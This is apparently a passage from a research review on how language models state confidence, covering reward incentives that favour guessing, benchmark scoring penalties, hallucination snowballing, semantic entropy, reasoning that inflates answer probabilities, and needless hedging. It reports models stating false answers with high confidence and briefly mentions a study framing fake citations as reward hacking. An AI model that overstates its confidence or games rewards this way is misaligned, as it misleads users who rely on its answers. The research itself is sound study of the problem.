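A version of the PPO-M loss adapted for DPO worked better. In Mistral 7B, it reduced the ECE on commonsense questions from 0.177 to 0.051 and raised the AUROC from 0.574 to 0.617. On mathematics problems that the model worked through step by step, the AUROC rose from 0.525 to 0.718. Further DPO training on the same pairs, without the confidence scores, raised the AUROC only to 0.595, so most of that gain came from the new loss.

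### Overconfidence from other stages

Preference training explains models' overconfident wording better than their overconfident numerical estimates. Zhou and colleagues compared versions of GPT-3 from successive stages of training. The base and supervised versions used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the version trained with RLHF did the reverse. Current assistants seem to leave out hedges more than they add emphasis. In the 2026 tests by Sadi and colleagues, only 2.1% of wrong answers were emphatically assertive, but three-quarters had no hedge. A reward that penalises hedges but doesn't favour strengtheners should produce this pattern.

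Llama 3 8B already overstated its confidence after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. On commonsense questions, it gave an average confidence of about 0.93 and got 72% right. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it averaged about 0.87 and got 41% right. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) lists pretraining text and instruction-tuning examples as further sources of bias in how models express uncertainty, and either could have contributed here.

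Raters' preferences also cannot explain overconfidence that develops during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses no raters and no learned reward model. A model may have learned assertive habits from earlier preference training, as Olmo 3 could have from DPO, but any further rise in confidence must come from the right-or-wrong reward or from how the model learns to reason.

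## Overconfidence learned from right-or-wrong scoring

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually gives a response 1 point if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise. A model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average if it answers and 0 if it says "I don't know", so guessing has a higher average score whenever there is any chance of success. A wrong answer scores 0 whether the model states it as certain or hedges, and so does an honest "I don't know".

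GRPO compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same question. Suppose ten responses include two right answers, five confident wrong ones and three "I don't know"s. The average reward is 0.2, so the right answers score 0.8 above it and all the others 0.2 below. Training then discourages each "I don't know" as much as each confident error. If none of the responses had been right, all the rewards would equal the average and the model would learn nothing from the question. The model therefore learns to avoid "I don't know" from questions it sometimes gets right, and this does harm if it also starts guessing on questions it can't answer.

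### The same incentive in benchmarks

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks also reward guessing. They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood. For example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation starts with base training. They show that generating only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones, and derive a lower bound:

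error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The misclassification rate is how often the model's probabilities fail to separate valid statements from false ones in an even mix of the two. |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of possible valid and false statements. δ measures one kind of miscalibration, which base training tends to keep small. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones unless it has learned that person's birthday. In a simplified setting, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

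A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but that would make δ large. Even then, it could state accurate confidence in the answers it does give, because δ concerns the probabilities the model assigns to whole pieces of text rather than the confidence it states.

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but most benchmarks score abstentions as failures. Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess might earn a point and an abstention never does, so a model gets the best expected score by never abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks, most of them from popular leaderboards, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, grades answers from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" might still earn only 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer with factual errors could earn 5 or 6. Because developers use benchmark scores to choose their data and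 training methods, they may favour models that guess.

In his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala calls the paper he co-wrote "entirely theoretical". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, adds experiments on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. One experiment compares two OpenAI models, first with the plain questions and then with an instruction to guess when unsure.

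| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5 mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5 mini, even though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When told to guess, GPT-5 mini answered another 61.7% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points. About 9% of its extra guesses were right, so it had mostly been declining questions it couldn't answer.

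In another experiment, four leading models each answered every question twice, and a model abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The table shows the effect of this check on the plain questions. Each error rate is the model's accuracy minus its score when each wrong answer loses a point.

| Model | Right | Right, with check | Wrong | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
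| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, even though it removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors. This shows that the incentive exists, but not that it explains why today's models guess. OpenAI released GPT-5 mini even though it declined most of these questions and so scored below o4-mini on accuracy. This suggests that benchmark scores don't fully determine what developers do.

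### Objections to the guessing account

Training can make a language model more likely to say "I don't know", which is a continuation like any other. This is a problem for *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), which argues that incentives are the wrong explanation because a model must always produce a continuation and has no mechanism for withholding one, so rewards change only the style of what it produces. GPT-5 mini's refusals and the "can't answer" features that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku are also evidence against that argument. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, likewise argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain.

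A better objection is that the theory doesn't separate a lack of knowledge from the incentive to answer anyway. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes an experiment to separate them by comparing requests about obscure but real sources with unanswerable requests. The model is about equally poor at retrieving the facts in both cases, but an honest answer looks different. Without such a comparison, a confident false answer could reflect either cause or both.

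### Making wrong answers cost something

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for errors. For a chosen threshold *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points and "I don't know" scores 0. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

Since 1 − *t* is positive, the expected score is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. Answering then beats abstaining.

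With *t* at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds.) The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points for a threshold of 0.9.

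An examiner could create the same incentive by giving *t* points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) instead gives 1 − *t* for a right answer, −*t* for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so the expected score from answering is *p* − *t*.

The American SAT once penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks, whose results developers can't ignore, to do the same and to state the penalty in the question. If the penalty is hidden, a model can't adjust its caution to match, and the choice of penalty determines whether a cautious model or a bold one scores higher. The *Nature* paper acknowledges that real users rarely state a threshold, so a model that does well on these tests may still misjudge how much caution an ordinary question calls for.

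The penalty also affects only the decision to answer. With *t* at 0.75, a model should answer whether its chance of being right is 76% or 99%, and wording both answers as certain doesn't change its score. Rewards that score the stated confidence as well as the answer can distinguish these cases. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that the rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model can estimate its chance of being right.

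### Whether models respond to the penalty

Current models respond weakly and inconsistently to stated penalties. In the *Nature* experiments, Kalai and colleagues gave the four leading models thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, stated as partial credit for abstaining. The models generally abstained more as the threshold rose. But without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a threshold of 0.75 means fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

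Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models barely responded to larger penalties for wrong answers. They tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, on grade-school mathematics, graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE). The prompt gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, answering has a better expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 100/101, or about 99%. The models still answered almost every question, and their stated confidence barely changed.

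The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, counting an answer as an abstention if its stated confidence was too low for the penalty. The table shows the effect on HLE at penalties of 10 or more. Scores are divided by 1 plus the penalty, so a model that got everything wrong at a high penalty would score close to −1.

| Model | Stated confidence | Score from its own decisions | Score with the threshold applied |
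|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.67 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.51 | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 0.76 | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning version | 0.94 | −0.79 | −0.37 |

Wang and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that the models' confidence contains useful information that the models don't use when deciding whether to answer. The HLE results don't establish this. Abstaining on every question would have scored 0, which is better than any of the ten models scored with or without the threshold, so any rule that led to more abstentions would tend to help. The GPQA results are better evidence because the models got many of those questions right. Averaged over all the penalties, the threshold raised GPT-5 mini's GPQA score from 0.25 to 0.32, and every other model also improved.

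The wording of the prompt may explain part of why the models abstained so rarely, but probably not all of it. The prompt told them to "provide your best answer", which conflicts with the option to abstain. A second version kept that instruction but added that a model should abstain if it wasn't confident enough, and this made almost no difference.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews several other studies that also found that how abstention is offered can matter more than the stakes. In one, models were far more sensitive to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. In another, an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty. Models can also abstain too much. GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%, which would be right only if it had less than a 10% chance of answering each of those questions correctly.

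A model's confidence may still affect whether it answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates how the probability of abstaining depends on confidence and question difficulty, and calculates the confidence at which a model is equally likely to answer or abstain. A model could keep this threshold the same whatever the penalty. It could also base its decision on an internal confidence that differs from the number it states, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

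One would expect models to be insensitive to penalties if their training didn't penalise errors. But raters who dislike refusals could produce the same behaviour, so these experiments don't show that right-or-wrong scoring is the cause.

### Fewer "I don't know" answers after reasoning training

Comparing models before and after reasoning training gives better evidence about the cause. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary assistants with two kinds of reasoning model. One kind was trained by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The other also went through reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming. Each model was asked for an answer and a percentage confidence on AIME, a mathematics competition, and on factual questions. The last column of the table shows how many questions each model did not attempt across SimpleQA and a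 second factual test, FreshQA.

| Model | AIME accuracy | AIME ECE | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, ordinary assistant | 9.7% | 0.752 | 5.3% | 0.623 | 2,492 |
| Fine-tuned on R1's reasoning | 65.7% | 0.240 | 7.3% | 0.702 | 76 |
| With reinforcement learning as well | 51.3% | 0.183 | 6.8% | 0.624 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V3, ordinary assistant | 23.0% | 0.570 | 21.4% | 0.515 | 480 |
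| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning model | 68.0% | 0.136 | 29.7% | 0.324 | 81 |

Reasoning training improved calibration on mathematics, which seems to contradict the idea that right-or-wrong rewards teach overconfidence, but much of the improvement came from higher accuracy. If both models were overconfident throughout, adding accuracy and ECE gives their average confidence on AIME, which was about 80% for DeepSeek-V3 and 82% for R1. Confidence hardly changed, while accuracy rose closer to it. R1's confidence also ranked right answers above wrong ones better than V3's did, with an AUROC of 0.942 against 0.798, which higher accuracy alone doesn't explain.

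On factual questions, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning models almost stopped saying "I don't know", but gained little by doing so. The fine-tuned model was right on 3.7% of the questions that the ordinary assistant had declined, with an average confidence of about 75% by the same calculation. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 11.4% of the questions that only it attempted, with an average confidence of about 49%. Attempting these questions raises both models' scores under right-or-wrong scoring, but would lower them heavily if each error lost 1 point.

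The timing doesn't fit a simple version of the guessing account, because nearly all of the drop came with supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then lowered the count only from 76 to 63, and in a pair of 14-billion-parameter models the count went from 102 to 103. Right-or-wrong rewards could still have contributed indirectly, since the fine-tuned models learned from the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned models also started from base models, so they may never have learned to abstain.

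The prompt also complicates the results, because Zeng and colleagues asked for the model's "best guess". A model that always answered was arguably following instructions better than one that declined. Reasoning training also doesn't always reduce abstention. Zeng and colleagues note that in earlier tests, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 declined more factual questions than GPT-4o and was better calibrated. The effect probably depends on what else the training includes.

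### How overconfident current models are

A model's overconfidence depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Wang and colleagues' results show this for four models released in 2025, with confidence and ECE averaged over all the penalties.

| Model | Confidence, GPQA | ECE, GPQA | Confidence, HLE | ECE, HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
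| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning version | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

Gemini 3 Flash looks well calibrated on GPQA and badly overconfident on HLE. Subtracting the ECE from its stated confidence gives an accuracy of roughly 88% on GPQA and 38% on HLE, but its stated confidence was only about 6 points lower on HLE. GPT-5 mini's confidence was 17 points lower on HLE than on GPQA, while its accuracy was about 65 points lower. The HLE figures come from only 128 questions at each penalty.

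Newer models are still overconfident. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, October 2026) had two GPT-6 models judge whether 9,852 texts contained a given type of error, such as a false fact or a contradiction. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 16 percentage points for gpt-6-sol and 18 for gpt-6-luna. Four specialised models that choose between fixed verdicts had smaller gaps, of 4 to 12 points.

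High confidence from gpt-6-sol was also a weak sign that it was right. It gave 88% of its judgements a confidence of at least 0.9, and those judgements contained 69% of its errors. Its high-confidence judgements were therefore wrong only about a fifth less often than its judgements overall (0.69/0.88 ≈ 0.78).

These gaps may not carry over to answering questions. Each model had to choose between two verdicts, so its confidence could not fall below 0.5, and any mistake in the datasets' labels would count as a confident error. The comparison between models is also uneven, because gpt-6-sol stated its own probabilities while the others returned a probability for each verdict directly. Liu and colleagues found that the choice of dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence among the models that returned verdict probabilities, while the choice of model explained only 15%.

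## How an answer commits itself as it is written

Some overconfidence arises while the model is writing. A language model produces an answer one token at a time, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a question *x* is therefore a product:

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × P(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

Only the probability of the first word depends on the question alone. Each later word also depends on the words already written. Suppose a model is asked whether 91 is prime, and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.55 and "No" 0.45. If it writes "Yes", it will probably go on to argue for that answer, because text that follows a "Yes" usually does. It becomes likely to claim that 91 has no divisors except 1 and itself, although 91 is 7 × 13. Nothing in the finished answer shows that the model was almost as likely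 to begin with "No".

### Mistakes that build on mistakes

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) named this effect hallucination snowballing. The researchers built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then explained it with at least one false claim. When they tested the models on those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 87%.

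A model that can recognise a claim as false had the knowledge to avoid it, so such errors don't simply reflect gaps in its knowledge, as people often assume. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models over-commit to an early mistake and then make others that they otherwise would not. The recognition rates are weaker evidence than they look because they count only false claims, so a model that rejected every claim would score 100%. The questions also tended to produce these errors, so the experiment shows that snowballing happens but not how common it is in ordinary use.

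*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) applies the idea to whole conversations. A false premise in the prompt, or a wrong answer that appears several times, strengthens the association between the text so far and the false continuation. On this account, it shouldn't matter who introduced the error. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found an ownership bias, in which tuned models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own turn, and this suggests that the source matters somewhat.

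### Variation within an answer and between answers

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. Token entropy applies this to the next token:

*H* = −Σ P(*v*) log P(*v*)

The sum is over every token *v* the model could write next, and researchers usually average *H* over the tokens in the answer. With natural logarithms, the entropy is about 0.06 when one token has a probability of 0.99 and a single other token has the remaining 0.01, and about 0.69 when two tokens each have a probability of 0.5.

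Semantic entropy applies the same formula to meanings. A researcher samples several answers to one question and uses a second model to group the answers that mean the same thing. In a simple version, the formula is

*SE* = −Σ *p*(*C*) log *p*(*C*)

where *p*(*C*) is the share of answers in group *C*. "1912" and "It opened in 1912" fall into one group, so differences in phrasing don't count as uncertainty. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced the measure in 2023, as Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, recount, and Farquhar and colleagues published further work on it in 2024.

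Token entropy and semantic entropy can give opposite results. Suppose someone asks a model five times when a small-town bridge opened. Each response starts with a sentence of background and ends with a year. One mentions a flood in 1911 and gives 1912. Another connects the bridge to a railway and gives 1887. The other three tell different stories and give 1903, 1924 and 1931. In each response, the background has already determined the year by the time the model writes it, so the year has a probability of 0.99 and a token entropy of about 0.06 (treating the year as a single token). But the responses give five different years, at most one of which can be right. They therefore form five groups, and the semantic entropy is log 5, or about 1.61, the maximum for five answers.

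These numbers are consistent. If the five stories are equally likely, the probability of 1912 given only the question is about 0.2 × 0.99, or roughly 0.2. The model's uncertainty lies in the choice of story, and a measure that covers only the year misses it. Semantic entropy can mislead too, because it would be zero if the model gave the same false year all five times.

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes inconsistent answers from chatbots. Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and annotated repeated responses to 22 of the questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID. Many answers were reliable, and clear failures of consistency appeared in only "a handful of cases". In one of these, the model abandoned a coherent answer.

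Full Fact also found chatbots presenting outdated information as current, and rules from one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it. Someone who asks a question once can't tell whether the answer would have been different the next day. But daily testing doesn't show why answers change. A chatbot may retrieve different web pages on different days, and its developer may update it during the test.

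### Reasoning makes the answer predictable

Models that reason before answering write much more text that can commit them to a conclusion. Welch and colleagues studied this effect in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They argue that as the reasoning converges on a conclusion, the answer becomes easy to predict from the text before it. The answer's token probability then measures how well the answer agrees with the reasoning, whether or not the reasoning is right. They call this implicit answer conditioning.

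To follow the process, the researchers ran Qwen3-VL-8B on math problems with pictures. At each point in the reasoning, they calculated the probability that the model would give its eventual answer if it had to answer there, then subtracted the probability that it would give that answer without any reasoning. Some rise in this difference was inevitable, because they tracked whichever answer the reasoning ended on, but it rose at nearly the same rate for right and wrong answers.

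Welch and colleagues then measured how well different kinds of confidence identified the model's errors. Their score measures how quickly the error rate falls as they discard the least confident answers. It is 0 for discarding answers at random and 1 for discarding all the wrong ones first. The table shows the results on the same mathematics problems, with the last column for a version of the model trained to reason.

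| | Answering directly | Prompted to reason | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.6% | 70.4% | 80.3% |
| Score for the answer's token probability | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Score for the model's own yes-or-no rating | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Score for agreement among ten answers | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

Reasoning made the model more accurate but made the token probability of its answer nearly useless for finding errors. This is probably because reasoning raised the probability by different amounts on different questions and crowded the probabilities together near 1. An equal average rise for right and wrong answers would not have this effect by itself, because it would leave the gap between their average probabilities unchanged.

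Agreement became more useful, plausibly because each new attempt can take a different route, like the five stories about the bridge. But when the model identified breeds of cats and dogs, a task on which reasoning slightly lowered accuracy, the score for agreement fell from 0.53 to 0.26. On expert-level questions, agreement still had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.34 after reasoning, so the model often repeated the same wrong answer.

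To test their explanation, Welch and colleagues masked every mention of the model's final answer in its reasoning and recalculated that answer's probability. On 3,900 general-knowledge questions about images, this raised the score for token probability from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 it had without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. On the mathematics problems, masking the answer raised the score from 0.12 to 0.20, far below the 0.52 without reasoning. The results therefore strongly support the explanation for short factual answers. In mathematics, the working can imply a conclusion without stating the answer, and masking numbers may also damage the working.

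Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so the length of the reasoning doesn't explain the inflation. Repetition, however, raised confidence. The researchers asked the model to reason and answer again on 200 of the mathematics problems, with its earlier reasoning and answers still in the conversation. After a single round, the probability it assigned to its answer was close to 1, although it was not becoming more accurate.

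The effect isn't specific to images, since Yaldiz and colleagues had already found it in text models.

### More reasoning and stated confidence

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied stated confidence instead. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

The effect depended on whether more reasoning produced better answers. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, moving from low to high effort raised average accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA's factual questions, where reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, accuracy rose only a little and the ECE rose by much more.

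Mei and colleagues also looked at the questions a model got wrong at every level of effort. On these, extra reasoning raised the ECE by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Because every answer in this group is wrong, the ECE is the average stated confidence, so both models became more confident in answers that stayed wrong. However, the group leaves out every question that the extra reasoning helped to solve. A model whose confidence rose equally on all questions, in line with its overall accuracy, would also look more overconfident on the ones it still failed. Even so, a user who asks one of these questions gets less warning that the answer is wrong when the stated confidence rises.

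Mei and colleagues gave each model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the model and asked it to find flaws before rating its confidence in the original answer. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini became better calibrated, especially on SimpleQA. But Claude became more overconfident, and the share of its ratings between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

### Confidence at each step

A reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its answer, can express a different level of confidence at each step. Gani and colleagues adapted faithful calibration to reasoning traces by scoring each step as 1 minus the gap between the decisiveness of its wording and the model's internal confidence, then averaging the scores over the trace. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to rate decisiveness, and its ratings of short texts had a correlation of 0.88 with human ratings.

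The study compared three estimators of internal confidence:

- DeepConf uses token probabilities. At each position it averages −log P over the most probable candidates. If one candidate has nearly all the probability, the others have tiny probabilities and the average is large. The researchers divide the result by 8 and cap it at 1.
- Recurrent Confidence Chain (RCC) uses hidden states to judge how closely a step is connected to the previous one, and weights the step's token probabilities accordingly. It then blends the result *q* with the confidence carried over from earlier steps, *p_i* = δ*q_i* + (1 − δ)*p*_{*i*−1}, so early doubt persists.
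- The sampling estimator keeps the earlier steps fixed, generates ten continuations and takes the share that are consistent with the original step. It covers at most 20 steps per trace.

The estimators ranked the question sets differently and also differed on how well the wording tracked internal confidence. Across traces, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with DeepConf but only 0.10 with the sampling estimator. Which model was more faithful also depended on the estimator. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than QwQ-32B under DeepConf (0.78 against 0.76) and RCC (0.77 against 0.73), but slightly lower under sampling (0.66 against 0.67).

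None of the three directly measures variation between complete answers. The sampling estimator comes closest, but after the first step it samples only continuations of what is already written. If a trace already relies on the flood of 1911, ten continuations from that point may all lead to 1912, although a new attempt might start with the railway instead. High confidence at a late step can therefore result merely from the earlier steps in the trace.

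Gani and colleagues describe the scores as moderate, but the scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. Their version of the metric averages only over the range of confidence that a model uses. If a model's internal confidence always lay between 0.6 and 0.9, the model could word every step with a decisiveness of 0.75 and score at least 0.85 without conveying any differences in confidence. Most of the reported averages are below 0.8.

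Prompts that had made ordinary assistants more faithful improved the reasoning models' accuracy, but the average change in faithfulness was about zero under all three estimators. One prompt asked for wording that reflected the model's confidence, and another also told the model that it had good access to its own uncertainty. Mei and colleagues likewise found that the choice of prompt made little difference to reasoning models' calibration.

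Training on reasoning traces changed how decisively models worded their answers much more than it changed their internal confidence. Gani and colleagues compared two tuned models with versions fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. On graduate-level questions, Llama 3.1 8B's decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while its internal confidence, as measured by RCC, rose from 0.84 to 0.89. Qwen2.5-7B's decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58, while its internal confidence stayed at about 0.92. The fine-tuned models hesitated and corrected themselves more in their writing, which the researchers interpret as caution that doesn't reflect internal uncertainty.

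Another explanation is that the internal estimates are too high. This comparison used only DeepConf and RCC, which both depend on token probabilities, and Welch and colleagues found that reasoning can inflate those probabilities. If so, the hesitant wording might predict errors better than the internal estimates do. When a trace sounds unsure but ends in a nearly certain answer, commitment may also link several failures in the same response.

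### Doubt that remains in the trace

Hesitation in a reasoning trace does carry information about whether the answer is right. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, counted hedges in the traces of seven models, along with phrases such as "let me check" that show the model acting on its doubt. Their ratio is

*HVR* = hedges / (checks + 1)

A trace with four hedges and no checks scores 4, and one with four hedges and three checks scores 1. Models differ in how they express doubt, so the researchers built a separate list of expressions for each model from 90 of its traces. This did not require knowing which answers were right.

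Across 5,455 responses to three sets of multiple-choice questions, a quarter of the traces contained no hedges, and 96.1% of those led to a right answer. Accuracy over all the responses was roughly 80%, judging by the improvement the paper reports for its full method. The researchers re-examined the 54 unhedged answers marked wrong and attributed all but 8 to faulty grading or ambiguous questions, which would raise their accuracy on unhedged answers to 99.4%. The 96.1% figure is safer, because rechecking only the answers marked wrong can't lower the accuracy.

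Pandey and colleagues' full score, SELFDOUBT, combines the ratio with the model's stated confidence. It had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.75 for stated confidence alone and 0.74 for semantic entropy, which compared ten sampled answers per question. The ratio alone, which requires only counting words in one trace, also scored 0.75.

The model may omit hedges partly because some questions are easy and need little deliberation. Hedges would then still help someone decide which answers to check, but they would be weaker evidence that the model had detected an error in its own reasoning. The results also come only from multiple-choice questions, where the model weighs a fixed set of options.

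The method depends on how much of a model's reasoning the developer lets users see. Three of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, returned summaries of their reasoning instead of the full text. About half of the summaries from Claude and Grok had no hedges, and the answers that followed were right 98% of the time for Claude and 95% for Grok. Only 7 of Gemini's 775 summaries had no hedges, and 4 of those 7 answers were right.

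## Hedging without cause

Assistants also express doubt about answers they reliably get right. Researchers have studied this failure much less than overconfidence. Checking the answer is enough to reveal a confident error, but finding out whether a hedge on a right answer was justified takes more work.

### A test for a needless hedge

Asking the model the same question many times in separate conversations shows whether a hedge has a cause. If the model keeps giving the same right answer but still qualifies it with "I think" or a low percentage, the hedge has no cause. If the answers vary, the model is unsure and the hedge reflects that. If they agree but are wrong, the hedge understates the model's internal confidence but gives the user a useful warning.

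The number of attempts limits what the test can show. A model that is right 86% of the time has about a 5% chance of being right 20 times out of 20. So 20 right answers are enough to conclude that "I really have no idea" was a needless hedge, but not enough to conclude the same about "I'm fairly sure".

Many caveats do something other than express doubt about a claim. A warning not to combine two medicines is about safety, and "I think there may be a small slip in line 3" may only be polite. On a question of values, "people disagree about this" describes the dispute. A caveat can also state an assumption about something the user left out. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks about colleges in Rochester. The assistant should assume the user means the city in New York and mention that assumption.

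Another of OpenAI's examples shows that an answer has to be right when the question is asked. An assistant might give the 2022 census figure for Paraguay's population every time, but that figure is probably out of date, so a caveat about its age is justified.

The test can't settle cases where nobody knows the right answer. *Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?* quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which has a section on the model's "excessive uncertainty" when users ask about its own experiences. OpenAI, by contrast, tells its models not to make confident claims on that subject.

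### Easy and hard questions

The clearest evidence of misplaced doubt concerns stated confidence, not hedging words. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025, with a preregistered analysis plan. The models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. The table shows averages over the 11 models for four of the six question sets.

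| Questions | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Logic problems from the US law school admission test (LSAT) | 58.6% | 84.0% |
| True-or-false trivia | 82.0% | 92.4% |
| Reading questions from the SAT | 94.4% | 82.0% |
| Science trivia | 96.2% | 91.0% |

All of the 11 models except the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, were underconfident on both the SAT and the science questions. OpenAI's o3 got 97.7% of the SAT questions right with an average confidence of 75.6%. A test's difficulty also depends on the model. Four models got over 95% of the LSAT problems right, while the other seven got less than half. One of the four was o3, which was underconfident on the LSAT too, with 81.5% confidence and 96.5% accuracy.

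The prompts may explain part of the difference between tests. The published prompts for the SAT and science questions included the instruction to "give special consideration to how confident you should be", which could have lowered the models' stated confidence. The LSAT prompt had no such instruction.

Michael and colleagues designed another test, LifeEval, to vary the difficulty while keeping the kind of question the same. A typical question says that an American man has lived to at least 25 and asks how old he will be when he dies. The model gives an age and the probability that this guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A wider margin makes the question easier.

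The researchers could calculate the true probability from official US life tables. For a guess of *k* years and a margin of *r*, it is

*p* = Σ *S_i* × *q_i*, for every age *i* from *k* − *r* to *k* + *r*

Here *S_i* is the chance that the person survives from the stated age to age *i*, and *q_i* is the chance that someone who reaches age *i* dies at that age. The calculation scores each answer against a known probability instead of a single right-or-wrong outcome.

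With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but their guesses had only a 9.6% chance of being right. With a margin of 20 years, their confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. Poor guesses can't explain the gaps, because the best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time over the whole test, and ten of the 11 models came within four points of that.

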